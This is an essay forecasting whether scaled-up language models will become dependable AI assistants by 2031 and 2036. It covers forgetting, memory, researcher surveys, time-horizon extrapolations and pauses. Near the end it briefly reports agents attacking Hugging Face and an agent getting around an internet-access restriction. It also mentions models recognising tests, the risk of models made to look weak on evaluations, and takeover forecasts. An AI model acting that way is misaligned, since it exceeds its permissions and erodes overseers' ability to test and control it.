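A child encounters roughly 100 million words by age 13, according to the BabyLM Challenge, a research contest in training models on small amounts of text. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is 110,000 times as many. Patel's rough estimate in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* is a factor of a million. The child ends up knowing far less than the model, so the two haven't learned the same thing. But Sutskever argues that a 15-year-old knows what they do know more deeply than the model does.

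Part of the data gap between children and language models depends on what one counts as data. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes. That is about 10¹⁴ bytes, somewhat more than all of Llama 3's training text, so by this measure children aren't short of data. But most of that data seems unlikely to help with algebra, and children born blind still learn to speak and reason.

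Evolution is another possible explanation. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may be born with much of what driving requires. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement but doubts it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. The size of the genome supports his doubt. Its three billion letters, at two bits each, come to about 750 megabytes, which is far too little for an education but easily enough for a good method of learning. He takes human learning as proof that a better method exists, but allows that neurons may do more computation than people think.

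Abandoning language models wouldn't necessarily close the gap in learning efficiency between AI and people. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that Waymo's self-driving cars, which do learn from experience, have travelled more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. The article's writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida. At 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles, less than a hundred-thousandth of Waymo's distance on real roads. Waymo didn't need every one of those miles to learn to drive, but the comparison suggests that current deep learning in general is inefficient.

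The strongest reply is that inefficient training may not matter, because a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users care about how quickly the trained model learns new things during a session, and this has improved. For example, Astra had to work out unfamiliar games in few actions to get its high score on ARC-AGI-3.

That reply works where developers can produce the training data, most obviously in programming. It works much less well for the skills that Patel says developers can't drill by repetition, such as trading in financial markets or helping a candidate win an election, because useful examples are rare and each differs from the last. A learner that needs a million examples will never see enough to become good at these skills, though someone who learns from ten still can. It is still unclear whether training on many other tasks can substitute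 for the missing examples, but developers are spending billions of dollars on training environments in the hope that it can.

### Why is it hard to keep learning?

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so an assistant that spends six months on a company's accounts has the same parameters at the end as at the start. The obvious remedy is to keep training it on what happens at work, but new training tends to damage old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

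A model with two parameters, a and b, and output a·x₁ + b·x₂ is enough to show the cause. It has learned an old task, in which the input (1, 1) should give 2, with a = 1 and b = 1. A developer then trains it only on a new task, in which the input (1, 0) should give 3. The gradient raises a to 3 but doesn't change b, because b has no effect on the output when x₂ is 0. The old input now gives 4 instead of 2. The model could have done both tasks with a = 3 and b = −1, but the new data gave no gradient to lower b.

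Developers avoid this in ordinary training by mixing old examples with new ones. OpenAI did so when it added pretraining updates to InstructGPT's RL. Another approach protects the parameters that mattered most before. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), minimised

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of parameter i, Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depended on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. A high λ preserves old skills but leaves less freedom to learn new ones.

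Training a language model on new facts can make it much worse at answering other questions, but experiments in 2025 showed that this loss can be reduced. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on other questions. When they updated all the parameters, its score on those questions fell by 89 percent. When they instead used a model with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots it used unusually heavily for the new facts, it learned as much and its score fell by only 11 percent.

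Forgetting also varies with the training method. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that RL caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning when both reached the same level on a new task. How much the model forgot depended on how far training had moved its answers from the original ones, measured by the KL divergence also used in RL from human feedback. RL reinforces answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. A 2026 comparison of the two methods by Cheng and colleagues also suggested that RL causes less forgetting.

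In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues used RL to teach a model to rewrite a passage into notes that it would then train on. The model later answered 47.0 percent of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passage itself. But when the researchers gave it one passage after another, it increasingly forgot the earlier ones.

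At least one company has released a product that learns from use. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its suggestion model throughout the day, using programmers' decisions to accept or reject suggestions as the reward. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. But this system gets an enormous number of quick judgments on very short pieces of work. An AI assistant for an accountant would get a few vague comments a week, and nobody would mark its best decisions as correct.

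Learning on the job would raise practical problems even if researchers solved forgetting. A model that learned from one client's files might reveal them to another client. A developer would also have to keep testing a model that changes every day, because last month's safety results might no longer apply.

### Would a longer context be enough?

Perhaps an assistant can learn a job without changing its parameters. If new employees take about six months to become useful, a developer could try to fit six months of experience into the context window. Models already learn from text in that window without any risk of forgetting what they knew.

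Someone who read at 250 words a minute for six months of work, or about 1,000 hours, would get through about 15 million words, or 20 million tokens. OpenAI's published tests of long texts go up to about one million tokens. In a model like Kimi K2.6, the stored vectors for 20 million tokens would take up about 700 gigabytes, and the chips would have to read all of it to produce each new token. That is about 150 times as much as at 128,000 tokens. This would be expensive but not absurd, and designs that read only the relevant parts would cost much less.

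One reply to Sutton, in the discussion of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, is that continual learning can be a property of the whole system. A harness can store notes, past solutions and a client's preferences and fetch them when needed, so the assistant doesn't need a verbatim record. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed how much a model whose parameters don't change can gain from better memory software.

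Patel doubts that this is enough. He argues that people compress what they learn, and that this compression helps them generalise. An experienced bookkeeper has a feel for which invoices look wrong without consulting a transcript of every invoice, and that feel is difficult to put in a note. He also thinks the current arrangement wastes the most valuable data. By his estimate, 30 to 50 percent of a leading company's computation goes to serving users, and almost none of what the models encounter there improves them.

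Notes will probably work well for jobs in which a newcomer mostly learns facts, such as where a company keeps its files and which manager must approve a payment. They are less promising for jobs that require a skill few people can describe. The claim about assistants depends largely on how much professional work falls into each group, and the tests so far are too short to show this. A useful experiment would have an agent do the same job for several months, with notes, and compare its improvement with a new employee's.

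### What are the alternatives?

LeCun's preferred design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A video generator has to predict every pixel, including the movement of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA system first turns the scene into a more abstract vector and predicts only that. If E is the network that makes the vector and P is the predictor, training minimises

‖P(E(xₜ), aₜ) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖

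where xₜ is what the system sees at time t and aₜ is the action it takes. The system could cheat by giving every scene the same vector, which would make prediction perfect and useless, so developers need extra measures to prevent this. To plan, it tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal.

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained such a system on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, an impressively small amount. The system could control robot arms in laboratories it had never seen, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. But as Transformer points out, planning inside a world model has so far worked only on fairly short, specific tasks, which fall far short of office work. LeCun intends world models to replace language models at the centre of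 the system, but combining the two is at least as natural, since Meta's researchers also connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about video.

RL has also succeeded recently without human text. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), described Dreamer, which learns a world model from its own experience and practises inside it. It was the first program to find diamonds in the game Minecraft, a task that requires a long series of steps, without human examples. Dreamer's method would replace pretraining on text, but it has had no comparable success in professional work, where an assistant must understand instructions, contracts and colleagues, and so needs to learn human language.

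Marcus favours hybrids that combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), Trinh, Wu and colleagues paired a language model with a program that deduces every consequence of a diagram. When the program got stuck, the language model suggested a new point or line, and the program tried again. The pair solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier system. The language model learned from 100 million computer-generated proofs, so the system differs from a chatbot that has been given a new tool.

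Hybrids have arguably done best of the three by late 2026, though mostly as additions to language models. A model that writes proofs in Lean or runs its code against tests already uses a symbolic program to catch its mistakes. Marcus can fairly claim some credit for this. Hybrids could therefore succeed in a way that is compatible with "scale with additions", provided that the pretrained language model stays at the core.

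### What have surveys of researchers asked?

Critics most often quote a figure from the AAAI report. Its survey asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76 percent of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives the number of participants as 475. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* says that 67 percent were academics and 19 percent worked for companies. Participants chose which topics to answer, and only 31 percent answered the questions on robots and embodiment, so the 76 percent may be based on far fewer than 475 people.

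The question also differs from the claim about assistants. It covered all current AI approaches, although Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reworded it as a question about language models. It concerned AGI, which many people define as requiring more than reliable computer work. Most importantly, it was about scaling, so a researcher who expects language models to do most office work by 2032 with the help of two new training methods could honestly have answered "very unlikely".

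The survey is better evidence of what researchers think is missing. The AAAI panel named long-term planning, continual learning and memory for past events as weaknesses, much as Sutskever and Patel do. The Decoder also reports that 60 percent of respondents expected that at least half of the methods needed for human-like reasoning would have to be symbolic. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before most of the gains from reasoning models.

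Larger surveys have mostly asked when AI will reach certain milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) collected predictions from 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. It didn't ask which methods would produce such machines.

Researchers have misjudged methods before. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, as deep learning was taking off. It asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Respondents could choose as many as they liked, yet only 39.6 percent chose artificial neural networks, while 47.9 percent chose cognitive science. Expert opinion on methods is weaker evidence than a working system, but that isn't a reason to dismiss the 76 percent.

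### How have the sceptics' predictions done?

These are well-known predictions, not a random sample, and people tend to remember the most confident ones.

| Prediction | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: no model trained on text will learn that an object moves with the table under it | Wrong |
| *larger language models may disappoint you*: bigger models won't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not | Wrong, at least once later training counts |
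| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Wrong about progress, right that unreliability would persist |
| Chollet, 2024: language models are a dead end on the way to AGI | Undecided, though they now solve his original puzzles |
| Marcus and Davis, 2025: AI won't do a reasonable job on most messy tasks of over an hour within 12 months | Probably right |
| Sutskever, 2025: 100 times the scale won't transform everything | Untested |

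Marcus and Davis were responding to a forecast on social media that they thought was absurd. Twelve months later, OpenAI's agents were completing under a quarter of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, and soon afterwards Claude Opus 4.8 completed about a fifth of the desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Neither result covers all messy work, but in both cases the agents completed far fewer than "most" of the tasks.

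Sceptics have done badly when they named something that language models would never do, and much better when they predicted that the models would stay unreliable at ordinary work. A single success refutes a claim of "never", and developers can train for any example that becomes famous, whereas reliability requires success across a huge variety of cases that nobody has listed.

Forecasters without a strong public position have tended to underestimate AI test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both subject experts and people with excellent forecasting records underestimated scores on three well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted that year's progress about as accurately as those who expected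 it later, so one year of benchmark results evidently didn't favor either view.

Mathematics may be the clearest case of excessive caution. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, came about a year later. The forecast allowed for an early success, but few panelists can have expected one in 2026.

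## What might such assistants be able to do by 2031 and 2036?

The simplest way to look ahead is to take a current time horizon and assume that it keeps doubling at a steady rate. If the horizon is now H and doubles every d months, it reaches a longer length H* after

months = d × log₂(H*/H)

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while recent estimates put the doubling time close to four months. The 50% horizon would reach a month of work in about 14 months at the recent pace, or 24 at the older one.

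A much lower number is a better starting point for someone deciding whether to hand over a month of real work. Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI in October 2026 succeeded 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes. Reaching the same success rate on a month of work, which is 626 times as long, would take 9.3 doublings of task length, or 37 months at the recent pace and 65 at the older one.

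These two calculations use different success rates and cover different kinds of work. To separate the two effects, the table also includes the 80% horizon on METR's own tasks, which Naam gives as 4 hours for Mythos Preview.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Month of work, doubling every 4 months | Month of work, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success (16 hours, March 2026) | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
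| METR's tasks, 80% success (4 hours, March 2026) | 5.4 | January 2028 | May 2029 |
| Research at OpenAI, 80% success (16 minutes, October 2026) | 9.3 | November 2029 | March 2032 |

At the recent pace, requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent delays the projected date by eight months. Moving from METR's tasks to OpenAI's research delays it by almost two more years.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

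An agent with an 80% horizon of one month would still fail at one in five month-long jobs, and its user might not find out which ones for weeks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliable performance. He adds that models have plenty of room to improve on METR's existing tasks if the standard is 80% or 95%. This is a good reason to distrust the earliest dates in the table, but a weaker reason to doubt the upward trend, since the 80% horizon on those tasks has grown from a few seconds in 2020 to hours.

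The kind of work matters even more. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. If that holds for a 16-hour horizon, agents can already do about two months of such work. The same post estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than METR's. OpenAI's later figures suggest a bigger gap, since they imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October, at most a seventh of what METR had measured in March.

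Both doubling times in the table come from METR's tasks, so the last row applies a growth rate from one kind of work to another. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though from different starting levels, which gives this some support. But a rough curve through OpenAI's published success rates gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. At that rate, the horizon would double every 23 months, and agents wouldn't reach a month of work until 2044. Two noisy estimates seven months apart can't establish a trend, but they show how much the forecast depends on the assumption that METR's growth rate applies to other work, which nobody has tested for long.

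Growth may not be steady either. It could slow once RL's rapid growth ends, as the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026, though the post still gave a median estimate of three years to AGI. Growth could also speed up, even without automated research. A person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so each doubling may require less new skill than the one before. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one is 10 percent shorter than the previous one, the last row's 37 months fall to 25, and the horizon passes every finite length within 40 months.

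Disagreement about this is one reason researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have moved away from time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

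### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project publishes the best-known forecasts with short AI timelines. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

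In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the group's dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human research team in the world without any AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" before 2028, meaning AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. The first forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much.

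METR's estimate that AI-aided progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace was their largest single reason. They reached 2027 in several ways:

- Research taste is the ability to tell which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Extending its recent improvement in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Anthropic has published the share of its research tasks at different levels of automation. Extending those figures gives late 2027.
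- Extending researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- The group also took its full model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Their median date is February 2027. It moves later if the histories must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because they mostly extrapolate from about a year of data, much of it from Anthropic. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4 percent. Either the model was badly wrong, as the group believes, or the measurement is too high. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 80 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. Starting from a 4 percent chance, the probability that the speed-up is real rises to 0.032/(0.032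 + 0.096), or 25 percent. Those rates are only illustrative, and someone who already expected a speed-up would get a much higher probability.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own progress. Even so, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 percent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's more modest findings about its own research strengthened the case of critics who doubt there will be a runaway acceleration.

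Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the prediction precise enough to test and concluded that it was unlikely to come true. Anthropic's models may now meet Amodei's description in mathematics, but the results of Epoch AI's office trial are hard to reconcile with that description.

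Larger groups predict later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, and the forecasting site Metaculus collects predictions continuously. AI Impacts ran its survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in late 2023.

| Forecaster and date | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
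| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general" AI that passes a conversation test, school-level exams and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | general AI that also passes a harder conversation test and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
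| AI Impacts, 2023 | machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | machines able to take over every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

Part of the spread comes from how the questions were worded. The last two AI Impacts rows are 69 years apart, even though they come from the same survey and an occupation is just a collection of tasks. The researchers' two answers can't both come from a consistent model of the future. Metaculus's two dates are four years apart partly because the later one requires a robot, or at least the ability to control one.

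Different definitions can't explain the whole gap between these forecasts. The AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI would have to be at least as capable as the system in the institute's question, yet the project gives it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the institute's median expert expects the institute's system in 2050. The experts answered before METR's report on Anthropic came out, which may account for some of the gap. Most of it probably comes from disagreement about whether AI will soon speed up AI research and whether success on tasks with checkable results carries over to other tasks.

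None of these milestones exactly matches the powerful assistant, which would require less capability than Top-Expert-Dominating AI and should arrive before it. But an assistant has to be reliable, whereas a company could reasonably replace its programmers with agents that often fail, if the agents are cheap and can check one another's code.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, describes a world of chatbots, heavy investment and AI companions. In its scenario, the age of the AI assistant begins in 2026, after developers combine pretrained language models with the kind of agency that game-playing systems have. That is a good description of what happened, but he was much less accurate about some of the social effects. In a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts, a participant quotes him or a co-author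 as acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *biological anchors* report used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a network about as capable as a human brain, and then estimated when a developer could afford it. Her median for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to 2040. Mother Jones quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, though she hedged that remark heavily and called for far more and better evidence.

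The best test of a short forecast so far is *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They tried to make the story as plausible as its level of detail allowed, but did not intend every detail as a prediction. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that by September 2025 the world was about a month behind the scenario, though these early predictions were the easiest to check.

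By the end of that year the authors had grown more cautious. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that Kokotajlo now expected the scenario's main milestones around 2030, and that the group's new model forecast superintelligence in 2034. When the authors graded *AI 2027*, they found that overall progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. Second Thoughts points out that this average relied mostly on benchmark scores, data-centre construction and similar measures. The speed-up AI gave developers' work was only 17 percent of the predicted amount, although AI companies' revenue was at 80 percent and later exceeded the prediction.

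By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Within about 11 months, the group had moved its expected dates later by several years and then earlier by almost as much. Swings this large suggest that any single date needs an error bar of at least three years in each direction.

Individual forecasters have also erred in both directions. Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, saw fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he found that progress had instead been about 50 percent faster than the historical average, with no very large jumps. A year later, his forecast was too cautious. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt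 had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either.

Broad panels have more consistently underestimated the pace of progress, at least on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted lower scores on well-known benchmarks than models achieved. AI Impacts' respondents moved their forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

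Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its effect on people's work. This fits how developers train the models, because tests, unlike most jobs, resemble RL tasks. If this pattern continues, assistants in 2031 will do some impressive things earlier than most experts expect but still be less useful in an ordinary office than their test scores suggest.

### Three paths for dependable work

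The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired on behalf of about thirty governments, gives no date. According to its 2026 edition, progress by 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. The table shows what each possibility would mean for the 80% horizon on real research work, starting from Naam's 16 minutes.

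| Path | Doubling time | End of 2031 | End of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 23 months | 1.7 hours | 10 hours |
| Recent trends hold | 7 months | 3 weeks | over 20 years |
| AI-aided research accelerates progress | 4 months, then shorter | over 6 years | no useful limit |

"Stalls" means that dependable performance keeps improving only as slowly as it seems to have at OpenAI between March and October 2026. The middle path's doubling time of seven months is cautious, because METR's horizons have recently doubled much faster. But it is still more than three times the pace that OpenAI's data suggest for dependable work, so this path requires an improvement that hasn't shown up yet. Horizons of many years indicate only that the length of a job would no longer be what stops an agent from doing it, and they have no literal meaning.

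The tasks below are judgements about what such horizons would mean in practice, and the boundaries could easily be wrong.

### If progress stalls

In 2031 a programmer could give an assistant a new feature that would take an hour or two to write, and expect working code most of the time. As in 2026, an assistant could also do very large jobs that have a complete specification and a good set of tests, such as translating a program from one programming language to another. It couldn't look after a product for a month, because that involves responding to customers' complaints, which rarely come with tests.

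Assistants would help scientists search the literature, clean data, monitor experiments and write proofs that a computer can check. The scientists would still have to choose the research question and notice when a result is too good to be true. In an office, an assistant could match invoices to payments or draft a standard contract, and a person would deal with the exceptions. Closing the month's accounts would involve too many exceptions to delegate.

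For physical and interpersonal work, the assistant would mostly remain an adviser. It might help a plumber identify an old valve from a photograph, or prepare a social worker's notes before a visit, but a person would do the repair and make the visit.

By 2036 users could delegate a full day's work with the same confidence. This wouldn't amount to a powerful assistant, but it could still change many jobs a great deal. As chips and software improve, a model that costs too much for routine work in 2026 would become cheap, and companies would have had ten years to reorganise their work around its weaknesses.

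### If recent trends hold

An assistant in 2031 could take on a three-week project and succeed four times out of five. For example, a small company might describe a booking system, answer a few questions and receive a working version. The same assistant shouldn't have sole control over a hospital's drug-dispensing software, where one failure in five, or even in a thousand, would be unacceptable.

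A researcher could choose a question and delegate the rest of a computational study to an assistant, including the code, the analysis and the first draft. It is less clear whether the assistant could choose the question. Models did badly on METR's judgement tasks in 2026, and the ability to complete longer well-defined tasks doesn't guarantee better judgement. Biology and chemistry would still need people or robots in the laboratory.

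Office workers could give an assistant the monthly accounts, a complete bid for a contract, or a batch of insurance claims that required weeks of emails about missing documents. They would keep work that depends on relationships or on knowledge nobody has written down, such as negotiating with a union whose leaders they have known for years. A person would also have to be responsible for any errors in the accounts.

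Progress in robotics would depend on more than language models. Robots like those that Meta's V-JEPA 2 controlled in 2025 are far from what a care home would need. By 2031 robots might do many kinds of jobs in warehouses designed for them, while people still rewire old houses and calm frightened patients.

On this path, powerful assistants probably arrive around 2031 or 2032 and are well established by 2036. They would then do most computer-based projects from start to finish. People would spend more time deciding what they want, checking the most important results, and doing work where success takes years to judge.

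### If AI-aided research accelerates progress

This path requires the feedback from AI to AI research to be self-sustaining, and nobody has established that it is. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the recent acceleration.

If the feedback is strong, Lifland and colleagues' milestones could arrive before 2030. An assistant in 2031 could then run a software company's entire engineering department, or plan and carry out a programme of mathematical research that would once have taken decades. It might be able to do every office job done at a computer better than the person who has it.

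Some work would still be slow. A five-year clinical trial takes five years even if AI designs it perfectly, although better models might reduce the number of trials that fail. AI could design good household robots quickly, but companies would have to build millions of them before most people had one. They might have done so by 2036, and robots could be doing much of the physical work that people do today.

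How much interpersonal work assistants do would depend less on their ability than on what people want. Patients might accept a diagnosis made by an AI but prefer to hear it from a nurse. Citizens may insist on human judges even if software gives more consistent sentences.

A very capable system is a powerful assistant only if its users can rely on it to do what they ask. Lifland and colleagues think companies aren't on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher share its developers' aims, and that using a flawed one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. Zvi reports Paul Christiano's prediction that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months at the current pace. Christiano, who wrote about "prosaic" AGI in 2016, now sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself. Mother Jones calls such near dates an outlier, even among people who worry about AI takeover. On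 this path, the most important question about delegating work to AI would be whether people could still take it back.

### Pauses and agreed limits

Developers can also slow progress on purpose. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its RL work while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring, Help Net Security reports. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in RL meant to prepare its latest models for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned RL run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier RL environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped more of its training after an agent got around a restriction on internet access, and shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

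These pauses were short. If horizons double every four months, a two-week delay leaves them about 8 percent shorter than they would have been. A one-year halt would leave them at an eighth of their expected length, if no other research continued in the meantime. Users had GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so the shelved release evidently didn't delay OpenAI for long. Still, the pauses show that companies will stop profitable work after a serious incident, and further incidents seem likely as agents do more.

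According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a more predictable arrangement, in which developers agree on a first limit, based on log-perplexity and perhaps other measures, and specify what they must achieve in safety monitoring before anyone goes beyond it. He expects current auditing methods to become less effective as log-perplexity falls towards 0.68 to 0.70, partly because models will get better at recognising tests.

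Such a limit would be easier to verify than a promise to be careful, but it might not slow the development of assistants much. OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 even though their log-perplexity hardly fell. A developer that reached the limit could likewise keep improving its models with more RL, more computation per answer and better harnesses. Limits on performance in dangerous tasks would address this, but they would also give developers more reason to make their models look weak on the tests.

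The limit would also have to cover companies that never agreed to it. Hindustan Times asks whether Anthropic, which now has public shareholders, and developers of open-weight models would accept it. Lifland and colleagues go further than Pachocki and call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

Governments have moved slowly so far. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, which Zvi summarises, proposes five things for legislation to include. In the United States, requirements for independent audits are emerging through state laws, agreements with the White House and arguments in Congress, but Mother Jones notes that outside evaluators still get access only when companies allow it. Existing laws may delay the use of assistants more than new laws delay their development. In many countries, for instance, only a licensed professional can sign an audit or prescribe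 a drug.

### Why use could lag behind ability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI methods, the products built with them, and the way organisations work all change at different speeds, and they expect the last to take decades. Factories had electric motors for about 40 years before they saw large productivity gains, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes can kill people, because users there have good reason to demand evidence.

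*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argues that a new METR record won't by itself persuade large American companies to hand over control to agents. Even with better scores, a manager who delegates a week of work still needs to know who is liable for a mistake, which confidential files the agent can open, and how anyone will notice if it goes wrong.

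The delay in adoption could matter for both dates. Suppose a powerful assistant appears in 2030, 10 percent of suitable companies rely on it by 2031, and that share rises to 90 percent over the next ten years along a symmetrical S-shaped curve. Only half of those companies would rely on it by 2036. Someone looking at the economy in 2031 might conclude that the assistant didn't work.

One reason to expect faster adoption this time is that people can start using a new model through software they already have, without rebuilding a factory. Another is that AI companies' revenue has exceeded even the projection in *AI 2027*. Revenue doesn't measure how much customers trust the agents, though, since a company can spend heavily on a tool and still have employees check everything it does.

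Slow adoption outside AI companies also wouldn't necessarily slow AI research. AI companies adopt their own agents almost immediately and can reorganise their work around them without waiting for a regulator or a cautious customer. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that hospitals and accounting firms will adopt assistants slowly, assistants could keep improving quickly inside the companies that build them.
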